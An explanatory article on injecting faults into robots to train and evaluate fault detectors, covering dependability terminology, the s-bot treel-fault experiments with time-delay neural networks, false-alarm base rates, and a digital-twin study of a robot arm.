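# Using injected faults to train and test fault detectors in autonomous robots

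## Faults, fault injection and fault detectors

Fault injection is the practice of deliberately breaking part of a system and recording what happens. Engineers use it to test computers that are meant to keep working when a part breaks. Waiting for natural failures would take too long, since a dependable system can run for years between them (Benso and Di Carlo, *The Art of Fault Injection*, 2011). In robotics, injected faults also provide training data. A program can learn how a known fault shows up in sensor data from recordings of a robot driving with that fault. Engineers then test the finished program, called a fault detector, on further recordings of the same kind.

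Suppose a small robot with two driven wheels is crossing a room towards its charging station when grit jams the left wheel. The software keeps sending the same speed command to both motors and adding up the distance the wheels should have covered. After two seconds, the stored position is a metre ahead of the robot, which is pivoting around the stuck wheel and never reaches the charger.

Dependability research, the study of when a system's service deserves trust, has a separate word for each stage of this mishap. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, here the missed charger. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, here the wrong position in memory. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause"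 of an error, here the jam.

A fault does not always cause an error, and an error does not always cause a failure. If the wheel jams while the robot is parked, the fault is dormant and produces no error until the robot tries to drive. If the grit works loose after half a second and a ceiling camera corrects the stored position before the robot uses it to plan a turn, there is an error but no failure. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why an error may not cause a failure. The system may have redundancy, intended or not, or it may overwrite or not need the incorrect part of its state. An experimenter who injects a fault and sees the robot carry on as usual therefore learns little until they know whether the fault caused an error.

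The labels also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. The jam is a failure of the wheel drive, caused by the grit, but a fault in the robot as a whole. Some robotics papers instead call the deviation itself the fault, so a robot that veers left has a fault whatever the reason. It helps to check which meaning each paper uses before comparing two detectors, because one may respond to broken parts and the other to odd behaviour.

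### Kinds of fault and ways of injecting them

A permanent fault stays until someone repairs it. A transient fault appears and goes away, as when a charged particle strikes a chip and flips a single bit of memory. An intermittent fault keeps coming back, as when a loose connector breaks contact whenever the robot goes over a bump. Engineers also classify faults by their effect on a signal. A stuck-at fault holds a point in a circuit at one value. A robot's distance sensor has a similar fault if it reports 80 centimetres whatever is in front of it. This fault is hard to detect because the reading is plausible, and is correct whenever a wall happens to be 80 centimetres away.

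*Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) surveys ways to inject faults into computers. Hardware injection acts on the physical machine. An engineer can attach probes to a chip's pins to change the currents there, or put a socket between the chip and the circuit board to force chosen values onto the pins. Heavy-ion radiation and electromagnetic fields reach the inside of a chip without contact and resemble natural disturbances, but the engineer cannot control exactly when and where they cause faults. On a robot, hardware injection can be as simple as blocking a wheel or pulling out a cable.

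Software injection imitates the effect of a hardware fault by changing data or instructions. The engineer can alter the program before it is loaded, or have a timer or a chosen event trigger the change while it runs. On a robot, a few lines of code between the sensor and the control program can imitate a dead sensor by replacing every reading with zero. Software injection is inexpensive and leaves the robot intact. However, Hsueh and colleagues note that software cannot reach every location in the hardware, that the extra code may disturb the program under test, and that the timing of the injection is too coarse to capture some short-lived effects.

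In simulation, engineers inject faults into a model of the robot, so they can reach any part the model contains and test faults that would wreck a real drone or car. Benso and Di Carlo note that the results are only as good as the model. For example, a simulated wheel that jams cleanly may behave little like a real one that grinds and slips.

The choice of injection method affects which detectors are tested thoroughly. Hsueh and colleagues describe experiments on MARS, a fault-tolerant computer from the Technical University of Vienna, that compared radiation, electromagnetic interference and pin-level injection. Pin-level faults were better at exercising the detection mechanisms outside the processor, while radiation and interference were better at exercising the software checks. Using only one method would have left some of the machine's detection mechanisms almost untested.

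Bit flips are also easier to inject than permanent or intermittent faults. To flip a bit, a tool only has to pause the program, change the bit and let the program continue. For a permanent or intermittent fault, the tool must keep the faulty value in place even when the program writes a new one. A fault model lists the faults to inject, with their locations, times, durations and sizes. Benso and Di Carlo complain that researchers often choose a fault model to suit the tool they already have. The problem of representativeness is whether the listed faults resemble those that occur in use.

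### The four parts of an injection experiment

*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) gives the classical description of an injection experiment. It characterises a series of experiments by four sets: faults, activations, readouts and measures. The experimenter injects the faults while the system runs the activations, which are inputs and tasks that give the faults a chance to have an effect. The readouts are records of the system's behaviour, and the measures are figures computed from them.

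For the robot with the jammed wheel, the faults might be jams of either wheel at different times. The activations would be the drives across the room, and the readouts would be a log of wheel speeds, positions and alarms. The measures would be the share of jams the robot detected and how long it took to detect them.

The activations are easy to neglect, but they can determine the result. Ferrari, a software injection tool from the University of Texas, put faults into a computer's input and output routines and its system libraries, and many of them went undetected. Hsueh and colleagues attribute this to programs using those routines less often. Likewise, a test in which a robot only drives straight ahead will not reveal a broken side sensor that matters only in turns.

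Benso and Di Carlo give the size of the fault space, the set of possible injection experiments, as *M × L × T*, where *M* is the number of fault types, *L* the number of locations and *T* the number of possible injection times. Three types of fault in ten sensors, starting at any full second of a ten-minute run, make 3 × 10 × 600 = 18,000 experiments. Running them all on one real robot would take 125 days without a pause for a single task, so in practice experimenters draw a sample.

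Arlat and colleagues then classify each experiment by what happened to the fault. They set aside experiments in which the fault never produced an error, because these don't show how well the system handles errors. Messaline, an injection tool from the same laboratory, had a device at each injection point to sense whether the fault had become active. If there was an error, the system may or may not have detected it, and may have tolerated it or failed. The result is ambiguous when the system signals no error and its service stays correct. An unobserved mechanism may have removed the error, or the error may still be in memory and cause a failure after the experiment ends.

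### What a detector does and how to score it

A fault detector watches signals from the system and raises an alarm when a fault is present. It can miss a fault, or raise a false alarm when there is none. Missed faults can be very common. Hsueh and colleagues report that in tests with Xception, an injection tool from the University of Coimbra in Portugal, up to 73 percent of the faults injected into certain processor units led to wrong results that no mechanism detected. Engineers call such results silent data corruption.

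The proportion of faults detected is an estimate of the detector's coverage, the probability that it detects a fault given that one occurs. This estimate is of little use without the false alarm rate, since a detector that raises the alarm all the time would detect every fault. A false alarm rate that looks low can still be high enough that the robot's owner will soon switch the detector off. For example, a detector that checks the robot ten times a second and errs in one check out of a thousand will raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

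Detection latency is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. A robot driving at half a metre per second with a dead front sensor travels a metre during a two-second latency, which may be far enough to hit an obstacle. Injection makes latency much easier to measure because experimenters know when an injected fault began, whereas they often have to guess when a natural fault did.

Latency trades off against false alarms. If the detector raises an alarm only after five suspicious checks in a row, a single noisy reading no longer triggers it, but every true alarm comes later. The length of the experiment also affects the measured latency. Arlat and colleagues observe that when a run ends without an alarm, we cannot tell whether the detector missed the fault or would have caught it a little later. Averaging over only the faults it caught therefore underestimates its latency.

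### Where detectors get their idea of a fault

Some detectors use a model of the robot to predict sensor readings from the motor commands, and raise an alarm when the actual readings differ too much from the predictions. For example, one wheel's speed sensor might read zero when both wheels should be turning. These detectors need no examples of faults, but someone has to write the model, and a thick carpet or a heavy load can make the readings differ from the predictions even when nothing is broken. *Fault Injection, Detection and Treatment in Simulated Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) rates methods that search recorded data for fault patterns as usually less accurate than model-based ones, though they need less computation. Model-based methods can have this advantage in accuracy only where a good model exists, and there may not be one for a robot on rough ground.

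Other detectors learn from labelled recordings of the robot with and without faults. In *Fault detection in autonomous robots based on fault injection and learning*, Christensen, O'Grady and colleagues (2007) hypothesise that a hardware fault changes both the flow of sensor data and the actions of the control program, so a detector can infer the fault from those changes. Nobody has to specify how a jammed wheel affects the readings. A learning program needs many examples, but real faults are rare, so injection is useful for producing them. However, a detector trained only on jammed wheels and dead sensors may not react to a slipping belt.

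A detector can also be trained on normal behaviour alone and flag anything unusual as a possible fault. This method needs no list of faults and may catch one that nobody thought of. It may also raise a false alarm the first time the robot encounters a polished floor, because it can't distinguish unfamiliar conditions from faults.

These approaches can be combined. *A Hybrid Approach for Fault Detection*, a paper on autonomous physical agents, first runs a detector that needs no labels over a set of recordings, then trains a second detector using the first one's outputs, including its mistakes, as labels. The paper describes the combination as significantly more accurate than the first detector alone. Injection can test any detector, but only detectors that learn from labelled faults also need it for training.

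### Detecting faults, detecting failures and finding the cause

A failure detector signals that a task is going wrong, whether or not any part is broken. If a robot arm drops a wet glass although its motors, cameras and gripper all work, a failure detector should raise an alarm but a fault detector should not. If one of the arm's two cameras dies and the arm carries on with the other, only the fault detector should raise an alarm. We can therefore infer little about one kind of detector from the other's score, even if both use the same signals.

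Diagnosis goes beyond detecting a fault to identifying the faulty part and often what is wrong with it. A jammed left wheel and a dead speed sensor on that wheel both produce a reading of zero, so either fault is easy to detect, but telling them apart takes more evidence. A gyroscope, for instance, can show whether the robot is turning around a stuck wheel. The diagnosis affects what the robot should do next, because it may be able to drive home without a speed sensor but probably not with a jammed wheel.

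### Blaming the injected fault

All these experiments need a reference to compare the faulty system with, usually a run of the same task without injected faults, often called a golden run. Hsueh and colleagues describe how FIST, an injection system from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used a second processor as its reference. Both processors were part of a small computer in a vacuum chamber, with the one being tested directly under a radiation source. A difference between the two showed that the radiation had flipped a bit.

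That inference assumes that a system without an injected fault behaves correctly, so the experimenter can attribute any deviation to the injected fault. This is a very good assumption for two processors running the same program, but it was never quite true of large systems. Avižienis and colleagues note that most of the design faults left in large, complex software are elusive, meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of conditions that are very hard to reproduce. These faults can also become active during a reference run.

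Self-driving cars fit the assumption even less well. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen et al., 2020) describes two complementary standards. ISO 26262 covers failures of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and ISO/PAS 21448 covers hazards that arise without any system failure. The assumption still holds if "fault" means any hypothesised cause of an error, including a poor design or a gap in the data from which a robot learned. But this broad definition doesn't help an experimenter work out what caused a particular failure. For example, an arm that has learned to pick up cups might drop one in ten even when all its parts work. If the experimenter blurs its camera and the arm drops a cup, the blur may have caused the drop, or the arm might have dropped the cup anyway. A single run can't show which, so the experimenter has to compare how often the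 arm drops the cup over many runs with the blur and many without.

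## The s-bot experiments: a detector trained on injected faults

When a small robot running a hand-written program for a simple task goes wrong, the cause is usually clear. If it has been following a line for a minute and veers off just after an experimenter disables one of its tracks, the disabled track is almost certainly the reason. Researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles trained fault detectors on robots like this. Because they knew exactly when they had injected each fault, they could label every moment of a recording as normal or faulty without judging the robot's behaviour. Christensen, O'Grady and colleagues (2007) reported a first version of the method in *Automatic Synthesis of Fault Detection Modules for Mobile Robots* and tried it in three experiments with real robots. In a longer study, Christensen and colleagues extended it to faulty sensors, variations in the task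 and faults in another robot.

The method is based on the hypothesis that a hardware fault changes the data flowing into and out of the robot's control program enough to distinguish a faulty robot from a working one. Every 0.10 or 0.15 seconds, depending on the task, the control program reads the sensors, selects an action and sends commands to the motors. The fault detector is a separate piece of software that receives copies of the sensor readings and motor commands but does not affect them. It needs no information about how the control program works, but the researchers assume that the program is correct.

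Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier detector by Skoundrianos and Tzafestas, who trained neural networks to predict each wheel's speed from its motor voltage and then compared the prediction with the measured speed. Other researchers ran a separate model of the robot for every possible fault and checked which one best matched the robot's behaviour. The s-bot detector needs only a single network and the data the robot already collects for its task. Avoiding special hardware matters most for household robots, which must be cheap, and for swarms, where every extra sensor must be added to hundreds of machines.

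### Overriding the motor commands

The s-bot is a small research robot with light and proximity sensors, a ring of coloured lights, a gripper for holding on to other s-bots, and a camera that captures its whole surroundings in a curved mirror. It drives on two "treels", which combine tracks and wheels. The researchers concentrated on the treels because their moving parts are in almost constant use and most of the robot's faults occur there. Treel faults are also harder to detect than sensor faults, which often cause an immediate, abrupt change in the sensor's readings. A treel fault only shows up when the robot's actions don't have their expected consequences.

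The experiments imitated two faults, which the researchers call "stuck-at-zero" and "stuck-at-constant". In a stuck-at-zero fault, the strap that carries power from the motor to the treel breaks or jumps out of place, and the treel stops. In a stuck-at-constant fault, part of the robot's software crashes and leaves a motor running at an undefined speed that the control program can no longer change.

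To inject either fault, the researchers modified the low-level software between the control program and the motors. From a chosen moment on, this software discarded every command for the affected treel and substituted a speed of zero for a stuck-at-zero fault, or a random constant speed for a stuck-at-constant fault. The control program kept sending commands as usual. Each fault was equally likely to be either type, and equally likely to affect one treel or both.

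The researchers injected faults by overriding the commands on a real robot, rather than recording a broken robot or a simulated one. This gave them real sensor noise and real floor contact, and they could remove a fault by restarting the software. But an injected fault may not behave exactly like a real one. For example, a motor commanded to stand still may hold its treel in place, whereas a treel with a broken strap may roll freely when the other one drags the robot around.

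### Three tasks and 180 runs

All three tasks took place in a walled arena of 180 by 180 centimetres. In the first, called "find perimeter", an s-bot followed the edge of a dark square on a light floor, with a lamp in the middle of the square. Its detector received readings from four ground sensors and eight light sensors.

In "follow the leader", one s-bot wanders around the arena and a second tries to stay 35 centimetres behind it. If the follower falls behind, the leader waits. In "connect to s-bot", one s-bot drives up to another that is standing still, grips it, holds on for 10 seconds, lets go, backs away and tries again. In these two tasks, the researchers injected treel faults only into the follower and the gripping robot.

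The researchers carried out 60 runs of each task. A run lasted 1,000 control cycles, which is 100 seconds in the perimeter task and 150 seconds in the other two. Each run began with a working robot. The researchers injected one fault at a random time, but never in the first or last 5 seconds, so on average the robot was faulty for half the run. For each task, they trained a detector on 40 runs and tested it on the other 20.

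### How the network works

One set of readings is rarely enough to reveal a treel fault. If an s-bot is standing still over the edge of the dark square, its ground sensors give the same readings whether it has just arrived or has been trying to leave for three seconds. The detector therefore needs data from the recent past. Christensen and colleagues used a time-delay neural network, an ordinary feed-forward network that takes both recent and current data as input. It has no internal memory, so it can use only the past data included in its input.

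The detector stores each cycle's sensor readings and motor commands in a delay line, a list whose entries move back one place whenever new data arrive. The network has ten groups of inputs, and each group takes a full set of readings and commands from a different place in the list. These places are spaced by the group distance, *d*, so in cycle *c*, group *t* (numbered 0 to 9) receives the data from cycle *c* − *t* × *d*. With a group distance of 5, the groups hold the data from the current cycle and from 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 45 cycles ago. In the perimeter task, this covers the last 4.5 seconds.

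The twelve sensor readings of the perimeter task therefore become 120 inputs, in addition to those for the motor commands. A camera image of 640 by 480 pixels is too large for a network of this size, so the robot's software reduces it first. The software finds the coloured lights of other s-bots, divides the view into 16 slices and gives the network one number per slice, based on the distance to the nearest light in that slice.

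All the inputs feed into five hidden neurons. Each multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum *a* into a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*)). A single output neuron does the same with these five numbers, and its result is the network's output for that cycle.

During training, the target output is 0 for every cycle before the injection and 1 for every cycle after it. If the output is 0.3 when a fault is present, the error is 0.7. Back-propagation, the training procedure, computes how much each weight contributed to the errors and changes the weights to reduce them. The trained detector raises an alarm whenever its output exceeds a threshold, and the researchers compared thresholds of 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90.

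The researchers also compared group distances from 1 to 10 in the perimeter task. A distance of 1, which gives the network only the last second of data, produced many more false positives. At a threshold of 0.10, the median was 34 per run, compared with 11 at a distance of 5. Latency had no clear relation to distance. The researchers chose a distance of 5 because it worked well in all three tasks. They compared distances on the same 20 runs they used to report performance, which normally makes the chosen setting look better than it is. The effect is probably small here, because distances above 4 gave similar results, and distances of 6 or more did slightly better than 5, with no faults undetected.

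### Faster alarms or fewer false ones

In one test run, the fault began at cycle 529. The detector's output rose past 0.10 at cycle 553 and past 0.90 at cycle 574, so using the higher threshold would have delayed detection by 21 cycles, or between two and just over three seconds depending on the task. The output had also briefly exceeded 0.50 at cycle 304, before the fault, which would have caused a false alarm with a threshold of 0.50 but not with one of 0.75.

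The same trade-off appears across the 20 perimeter runs. These are the results for a group distance of 5:

| Threshold | Median latency (cycles) | Median false positives (cycles per run) | Undetected faults (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 21 | 0 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 lowers the median number of false positives from 11 to 0 and delays detection by less than half a second. Raising it further can add up to another 0.35 seconds and leave one fault undetected, while the median stays at 0. But a median of 0 still allows for false positives in almost half the runs, so the higher thresholds may have a benefit that the table doesn't show.

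False positives are counted in cycles, so 11 of them could be a single false alarm lasting 1.1 seconds or 11 separate ones. The latencies leave out the faults the detector never caught. Leaving out one value of 20 hardly changes the median, but the omissions matter more in the gripping task, where the detector missed up to three faults.

The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Christensen and colleagues point out that if recovery takes a lot of resources, it may be worth waiting longer to avoid false alarms, but if an undetected fault can do serious harm, a quick alarm is worth some false ones. Adjusting the threshold is a convenient way to make this choice because it doesn't require retraining the network.

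The other two tasks were harder, in different ways. In follow the leader, the detector caught every fault at every threshold but raised more false alarms, with a median of 5 false-positive cycles per run at a threshold of 0.75. The researchers explain the false alarms by noting that the follower's camera shows the leader at a constant distance both when the robots are moving steadily in the same direction and when the follower's treels have stopped and the leader is waiting for it. The follower often detects nothing else that would distinguish the two situations, because its proximity sensors only register walls within about 10 centimetres.

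### Smoothing the output

Many of the false positives lasted only one or a few cycles, so the researchers tried averaging the network's output over the last 25 cycles and reporting a fault only when the average passed 0.75. One stray output then has little effect. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 when a fault appears and stays there, the average takes 19 cycles to pass 0.75, which is 1.9 seconds in the perimeter task and almost 3 seconds in the other two.

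Smoothing removed the false positives from every test run of all three tasks except one. That follow-the-leader run had 164, which amounts to nearly 25 seconds of false alarm in a 150-second run. Averaging over 25 cycles can't remove a false alarm that lasts longer than the averaging window, and two robots driving steadily in formation can produce one that long.

However, more faults went undetected. The number rose from one to two in the perimeter task and from two to five, a quarter of the test runs, in the gripping task. The follow-the-leader detector still missed none. Christensen and colleagues note that with a slower detector, more runs end before the alarm comes. A fault in the gripping task could begin as late as 5 seconds before the end, leaving only 33 cycles to detect it. The detector might have caught some of the five faults if the runs had lasted another minute, so a miss in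 these experiments is weaker evidence against it than it sounds.

### Faults with no visible effect

The gripping task also had the longest latencies, because the robot holds on to its partner for 10 seconds. If its treels have stopped working, the fault is dormant during this time because the robot is meant to stand still anyway. A stuck-at-constant fault may set the treels turning, but the robot's grip on its partner keeps it in place and hides the fault's effect. In both cases, the detector has no evidence of the fault until the robot lets go and tries to back away.

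The measured latency includes this waiting time. If a fault starts just after the robot has gripped its partner, 67 cycles can pass before there is anything to detect. Measuring from the fault's first visible effect would isolate the detector's own delay, but the robot's owner may care more about the total delay.

The waiting period probably makes training harder too. The target switches from 0 to 1 at the moment of injection, even if the data hasn't changed. The network is therefore trained on almost identical recordings of waiting robots, some labeled "normal" and others "faulty", and the output that minimizes its overall error is somewhere in between. Exact labels are one of the main advantages of fault injection, but they mark when the fault enters the hardware, which can be before it affects the data.

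The researchers first disabled one of the eight light sensors used in the perimeter task, but the robot completed the task just as well with the other seven. They then disabled two neighbouring sensors instead. The definition of a fault they had adopted requires an unacceptable deterioration in performance, so a single dead light sensor does not count as one.

A dead sensor that doesn't disturb the robot's task can still be a fault under the definition by Avižienis and colleagues. An alarm for it would be useful because the robot has lost its spare capacity, and the next dead sensor may stop it from doing its job. But an alarm that interrupts a robot that is working well is a nuisance. The researchers tested their detector only on faults that disturb the task, so the results provide little evidence about whether it could warn of trouble in advance.

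### Dead sensors and new versions of the task

In the sensor experiments, Christensen and colleagues injected faults into either the front ground sensor or the two light sensors. They trained one detector on 20 runs with each kind of fault and tested it on ten runs with each. At a threshold of 0.75, the detector had no false positives and a median latency of 7 cycles, compared with 20 for treel faults. This supports the idea that sensor faults are easier to detect because they change the data directly.

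They trained another detector on 20 runs with sensor faults and 20 with treel faults. It also had no false positives at this threshold, and its median latency was 20 cycles, the same as that of the detector for treel faults alone. The researchers conclude that one detector can cover both kinds. However, the combined detector seems to have been slower to catch sensor faults than the specialised one. Half of the test runs contained sensor faults, so if it had caught these as quickly, its median should have been well below 20. It may have needed more examples, since only half of its 40 training runs contained each kind of fault.

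The combined detector gives the same alarm for a dead light sensor as for a stuck treel. Christensen and colleagues suggest adding an output neuron for each fault, or training a separate network for each component, so that the robot could adapt its behaviour. For example, a robot that detected a broken gripper while pulling an object could push the object instead.

To test whether a detector still works when the task changes, the researchers added two versions of the gripping task. In one, the partner drives around until the two robots are within 30 centimetres of each other. In the other, the robot must connect to a chain of three s-bots. They trained a network with ten hidden neurons on 60 runs, half from the original task and a quarter from each new version, then tested it on 20 runs in the same proportions. At a threshold of 0.90, it missed one fault. With smoothing, it missed two faults,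 and only two of the 20 runs had any false positives.

Christensen and colleagues describe this detector as robust to variations in the task. But the training data included all three versions of the task, so the experiment shows that one small network can handle several known situations. It doesn't show how the network would perform in a new one. Testing that would require training the network on two versions and testing it on the third.

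The detector learns from the data of a particular control program doing a particular task. The first s-bot paper calls its detectors "task-dependent". A new task or a rewritten program changes the robot's normal flow of data, so the detector may need new training runs with newly injected faults.

### When the leader detects the follower's fault

A robot with a dead battery can't report the fault, so it helps if other robots can notice it. Researchers call this exogenous fault detection. In *Exogenous Fault Detection in a Collective Robotic Task*, Christensen, O'Grady and colleagues (2007) showed with real s-bots that a leader can detect faults in its follower. The only change to the method was that they labelled each cycle of the leader's own sensor data according to whether the follower had a fault. The two robots don't have to communicate, so a faulty follower can't corrupt the evidence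 by sending wrong messages.

In the longer study, the leader and the follower each ran a detector during the same 20 test runs, with a threshold of 0.75. Both detectors caught every fault. The median latency was 19 cycles for the leader and 14 for the follower, a difference of 0.75 seconds. Both had a median of 5 false-positive cycles. With smoothing, the leader's detector produced false positives in only two of the 20 runs.

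The leader did almost as well without access to the commands sent to the follower's treels, probably because its camera records the distance between the two robots, and the follower's own detector relies heavily on how that distance changes. The result might be much worse in a task where the robots don't react to each other so closely. Because the experiment used only two robots in fixed roles, there was also no need to work out which neighbour was at fault. Later swarm detectors had to do this by observing each neighbour separately.

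Christensen's doctoral dissertation, *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, adds a second way for robots to detect each other's faults, modelled on fireflies that flash in unison. Each s-bot flashes its red lights at regular intervals, and its neighbours adjust their own flashing until they all flash together. If a robot stops flashing, the others treat it as faulty. This method needs no training on injected faults, and it works even when the faulty robot has lost all power.

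A robot with a jammed treel can still flash, so the jam alone wouldn't alert neighbours that watch for missing flashes. Christensen combines the two methods by letting a robot that detects a fault in itself stop flashing to tell its neighbours. He tested the flashing method on real robots and in simulation, and found that a group whose members could carry out simulated repairs on each other survived relatively high failure rates. In such a group, a false alarm in one robot would also waste its neighbours' time, since they would come to repair a working robot.

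### Testing on the faults used for training

The 20 test runs of each task were new to the network, but their treel faults were of the same two types used in training, injected by the same software into the same model of robot in the same arena. The results therefore show how well a detector recognises new examples of the fault types it was trained on, but not how it would respond to a worn strap that slips and lets the treel turn at half speed, or to a treel that occasionally sticks for a second.

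The detector might catch these faults as well, because a network that has learned what happens when the robot's movement doesn't match its commands could react to any large mismatch, whatever the cause. But it might also have learned something much narrower, such as that sensor readings stop changing when both treels are stuck at zero. Training a detector only on stuck-at-zero faults and testing it on stuck-at-constant faults would have been a simple way to find out. Christensen and colleagues didn't report such a test, so their figures are best read as coverage of the listed faults.

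### How many alarms would be real?

The experiments also differ from ordinary use in that the robots were faulty about half the time. A robot in ordinary use works normally for most of its life, so its detector has far more opportunities for false alarms than for true ones.

Christensen and colleagues cite *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) on how often real faults occur. Carlson and Murphy collected failure data from thirteen robots of seven models over two years. The average time between failures was 8 hours, and the robots were available for use less than half the time. Suppose an s-bot has one real fault every 8 hours and its detector checks for faults ten times a second, as in the perimeter task. The detector makes 8 × 3,600 × 10 = 288,000 checks between faults. If one check in 10,000 produces a false alarm, there will be about 29 false alarms for every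 real fault. Even if the detector catches every fault, someone who inspects the robot after each alarm will find a fault only about once in 30 visits.

A rate of one in 10,000 is demanding by the standards of these experiments. The 20 perimeter runs together contain roughly 10,000 fault-free cycles, or less than 17 minutes of normal driving, so a single false-positive cycle among them would equal this rate. Even 20 runs without false positives would be too few to rule it out. At a threshold of 0.10, the median was 11 false-positive cycles in about 500. At that rate, the detector would give false alarms for more than 6,000 cycles between one real fault and the next.

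The figure of 29 is based on the assumption that cycles produce false alarms independently, so that nearly every false positive is a separate alarm. But with a group distance of 5, the network's inputs in one cycle share nine of their ten groups with the inputs five cycles later, so whatever caused one false positive is likely to cause more. If false positives came in bursts of ten, the same number of false-positive cycles would mean about three interruptions per real fault instead of 29, and the owner would find the detector much easier to tolerate. This is a good reason to report false alarms as separate events as well as in cycles.

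The 8-hour figure is also uncertain. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004) found an average of 24 hours between failures in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, using three years of data from 15 robots. They warn that the times between failures vary too widely for the averages to be reliable predictors. With 24 hours between faults, the same detector would raise about 86 false alarms for each real fault. An alarm from the same detector is therefore less likely to be real when the robot is more reliable.

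The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) gives a range of 6 to 20 hours between failures in the field, depending on the criteria. *Fault Tolerance in Control Architectures for Mobile Robots* (Crestani and Godary-Dejean) contrasts army robots, which had 1.16 failures a day, with the robots sent to the World Trade Center, which had 1.4 minor failures a minute. A detector that was meant to report every such minor failure, and did, would raise only one false alarm for about 23 true ones. The comparison is less favourable for the s-bot detector because it responds to a few specific faults, which make up only part of the failures in any of the surveys. The real faults it could detect would therefore be rarer than the averages suggest.

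The even split in the training data also affects how to interpret the network's output. An output of 0.90 may correspond to a 90 percent chance of a fault in data where half of all cycles are faulty, but the chance can be far lower in use. If a fault occurs every 8 hours and lasts 10 seconds before someone deals with it, only 100 cycles in 288,000 are faulty. The same evidence then corresponds to a probability of about 0.3 percent that the robot has a fault. A threshold that seems strict in the laboratory may therefore be much too low outside it.

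These calculations strengthen the case for smoothing. Christensen and colleagues argue that a delay of a few seconds does no harm in many tasks, while responding to an alarm takes up the time of a person or other robots. If most alarms will be false, it makes sense to accept a delay of two or three seconds to remove the short ones. The exception is a robot that can do damage in that time, such as one driving towards a staircase.

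False alarms can also do direct harm if the robot acts on them by itself. *Detection of Faulty Sensors Based on a Dynamic Bayesian Network* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a robot that steers through a doorway using 13 distance sensors and ignores any sensor that its detector judges to be faulty. The tests, all in simulation, still use a short list of five injected faults. One version of the detector removes whichever sensor has the least probable reading. When one sensor was stuck at a constant value, this version reduced the share of failed attempts from 14.6 to 3.4 percent. When no sensor was faulty, the robot never failed without a detector but failed in 4.2 percent of attempts with this one, presumably because it was ignoring a working sensor.

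The detector therefore prevents about 11 failures in every 100 attempts with this fault and causes about 4 in every 100 attempts without the fault. It prevents more failures than it causes only if a sensor is faulty in more than about 27 percent of attempts, and a robot with faults that frequent would be very unreliable. A second version removes a sensor only if its probability score falls below a fixed threshold. This version caused no failures when all the sensors worked, and with one stuck sensor the robot failed in 2.4 percent of attempts.

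## A robot arm diagnosed by a network trained on simulated faults

The s-bot detectors learned from faults injected into real robots. A computer can simulate thousands of faults overnight without damaging a robot, but a detector trained on them is useful only if it recognises faults in the real robot.

In *Use digital twins to support fault diagnosis from system-level condition-monitoring data* (2024), Mc Court, Mc Court and colleagues trained a neural network entirely on faults injected into the digital twin of a robot arm, then tested it on the arm itself. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular machine, tuned with measurements from that machine and connected to it. Most of the researchers were at the French engineering school CentraleSupélec.

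The arm is a small educational robot with six motors. Two of them turn and close the claw without affecting its path, so the study covers only the other four. The network has to identify the faulty motor and the kind of fault from the commands sent to the motors and the path of the claw. The motors also report their positions, which would make the task much easier, but the researchers withheld these readings because many machines don't have a sensor on every part.

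### Injecting faults into the twin

The twin first simulates how each motor responds to its commands, treating the joint as a spring with a damper. It then calculates the claw's position from the angles of the four joints. The researchers adjusted the stiffness, the damping and the motor controllers' settings to match the twin to tests on the real arm.

The researchers injected two types of fault: stuck motors and steady-state errors. A stuck motor stops turning and stays at its current angle. To simulate one, the researchers ran a normal simulation and then held the motor's angle constant from a chosen moment on. A motor with a steady-state error still turns but settles at the wrong angle, for example at 35 degrees when the command was 30. A worn position sensor can cause this. The researchers simulated it by adding a random offset to the motor's command. The offset was equally likely to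 be positive or negative, and its size lay between two limits they set.

Two types of fault in each of four motors make eight faulty states. The healthy state brings the total to nine classes, so random guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time.

The researchers simulated 3,600 ten-second runs, 400 for each class, with the arm making five random movements in each run. They trained the network on 90 percent of these runs and validated it on the rest. For testing, the real arm made the same kind of movements in 90 runs, ten for each class. The real arm could have made all 3,600 runs in ten hours, plus the time to set up the faults, so the twin saved less work here than it would for a robot on a production line.

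The researchers had no sensor on the real claw, so they calculated its path from the positions the motors reported. A sensor on the claw would add its own errors, which could make the real data differ even more from the simulated data.

The network is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Unlike the s-bot's network, it has an internal memory, which it updates at every time step. In the version with the most detailed results, the network received the claw's expected position, calculated from the commands, and the difference between that position and the actual one.

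### A network that never reported a healthy arm

Over five repetitions of the training, the network correctly classified an average of 98.12 percent of the training runs and 92.44 percent of the validation runs. On the real arm, it classified only 61.56 percent correctly. Accuracy on the real arm levelled off near 60 percent early in training, while accuracy on the simulated runs was still rising, so longer training on the same data would probably not have helped.

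The results for each class show where the network failed. Recall is the share of runs in a class that the network recognised, and precision is the share of its reports of that class that were correct.

| Real state of the arm | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | undefined |
| Motor 1, steady-state error | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Motor 1, stuck | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Motor 2, steady-state error | 0.70 | 0.49 |
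| Motor 2, stuck | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Motor 3, steady-state error | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Motor 3, stuck | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Motor 4, steady-state error | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Motor 4, stuck | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The network classified every real run as faulty, including the healthy ones, so its precision for the healthy class is undefined. This failure has little effect on the overall accuracy because only one test run in nine was healthy. On an arm in ordinary use, where nearly every run is healthy, the accuracy would be close to zero.

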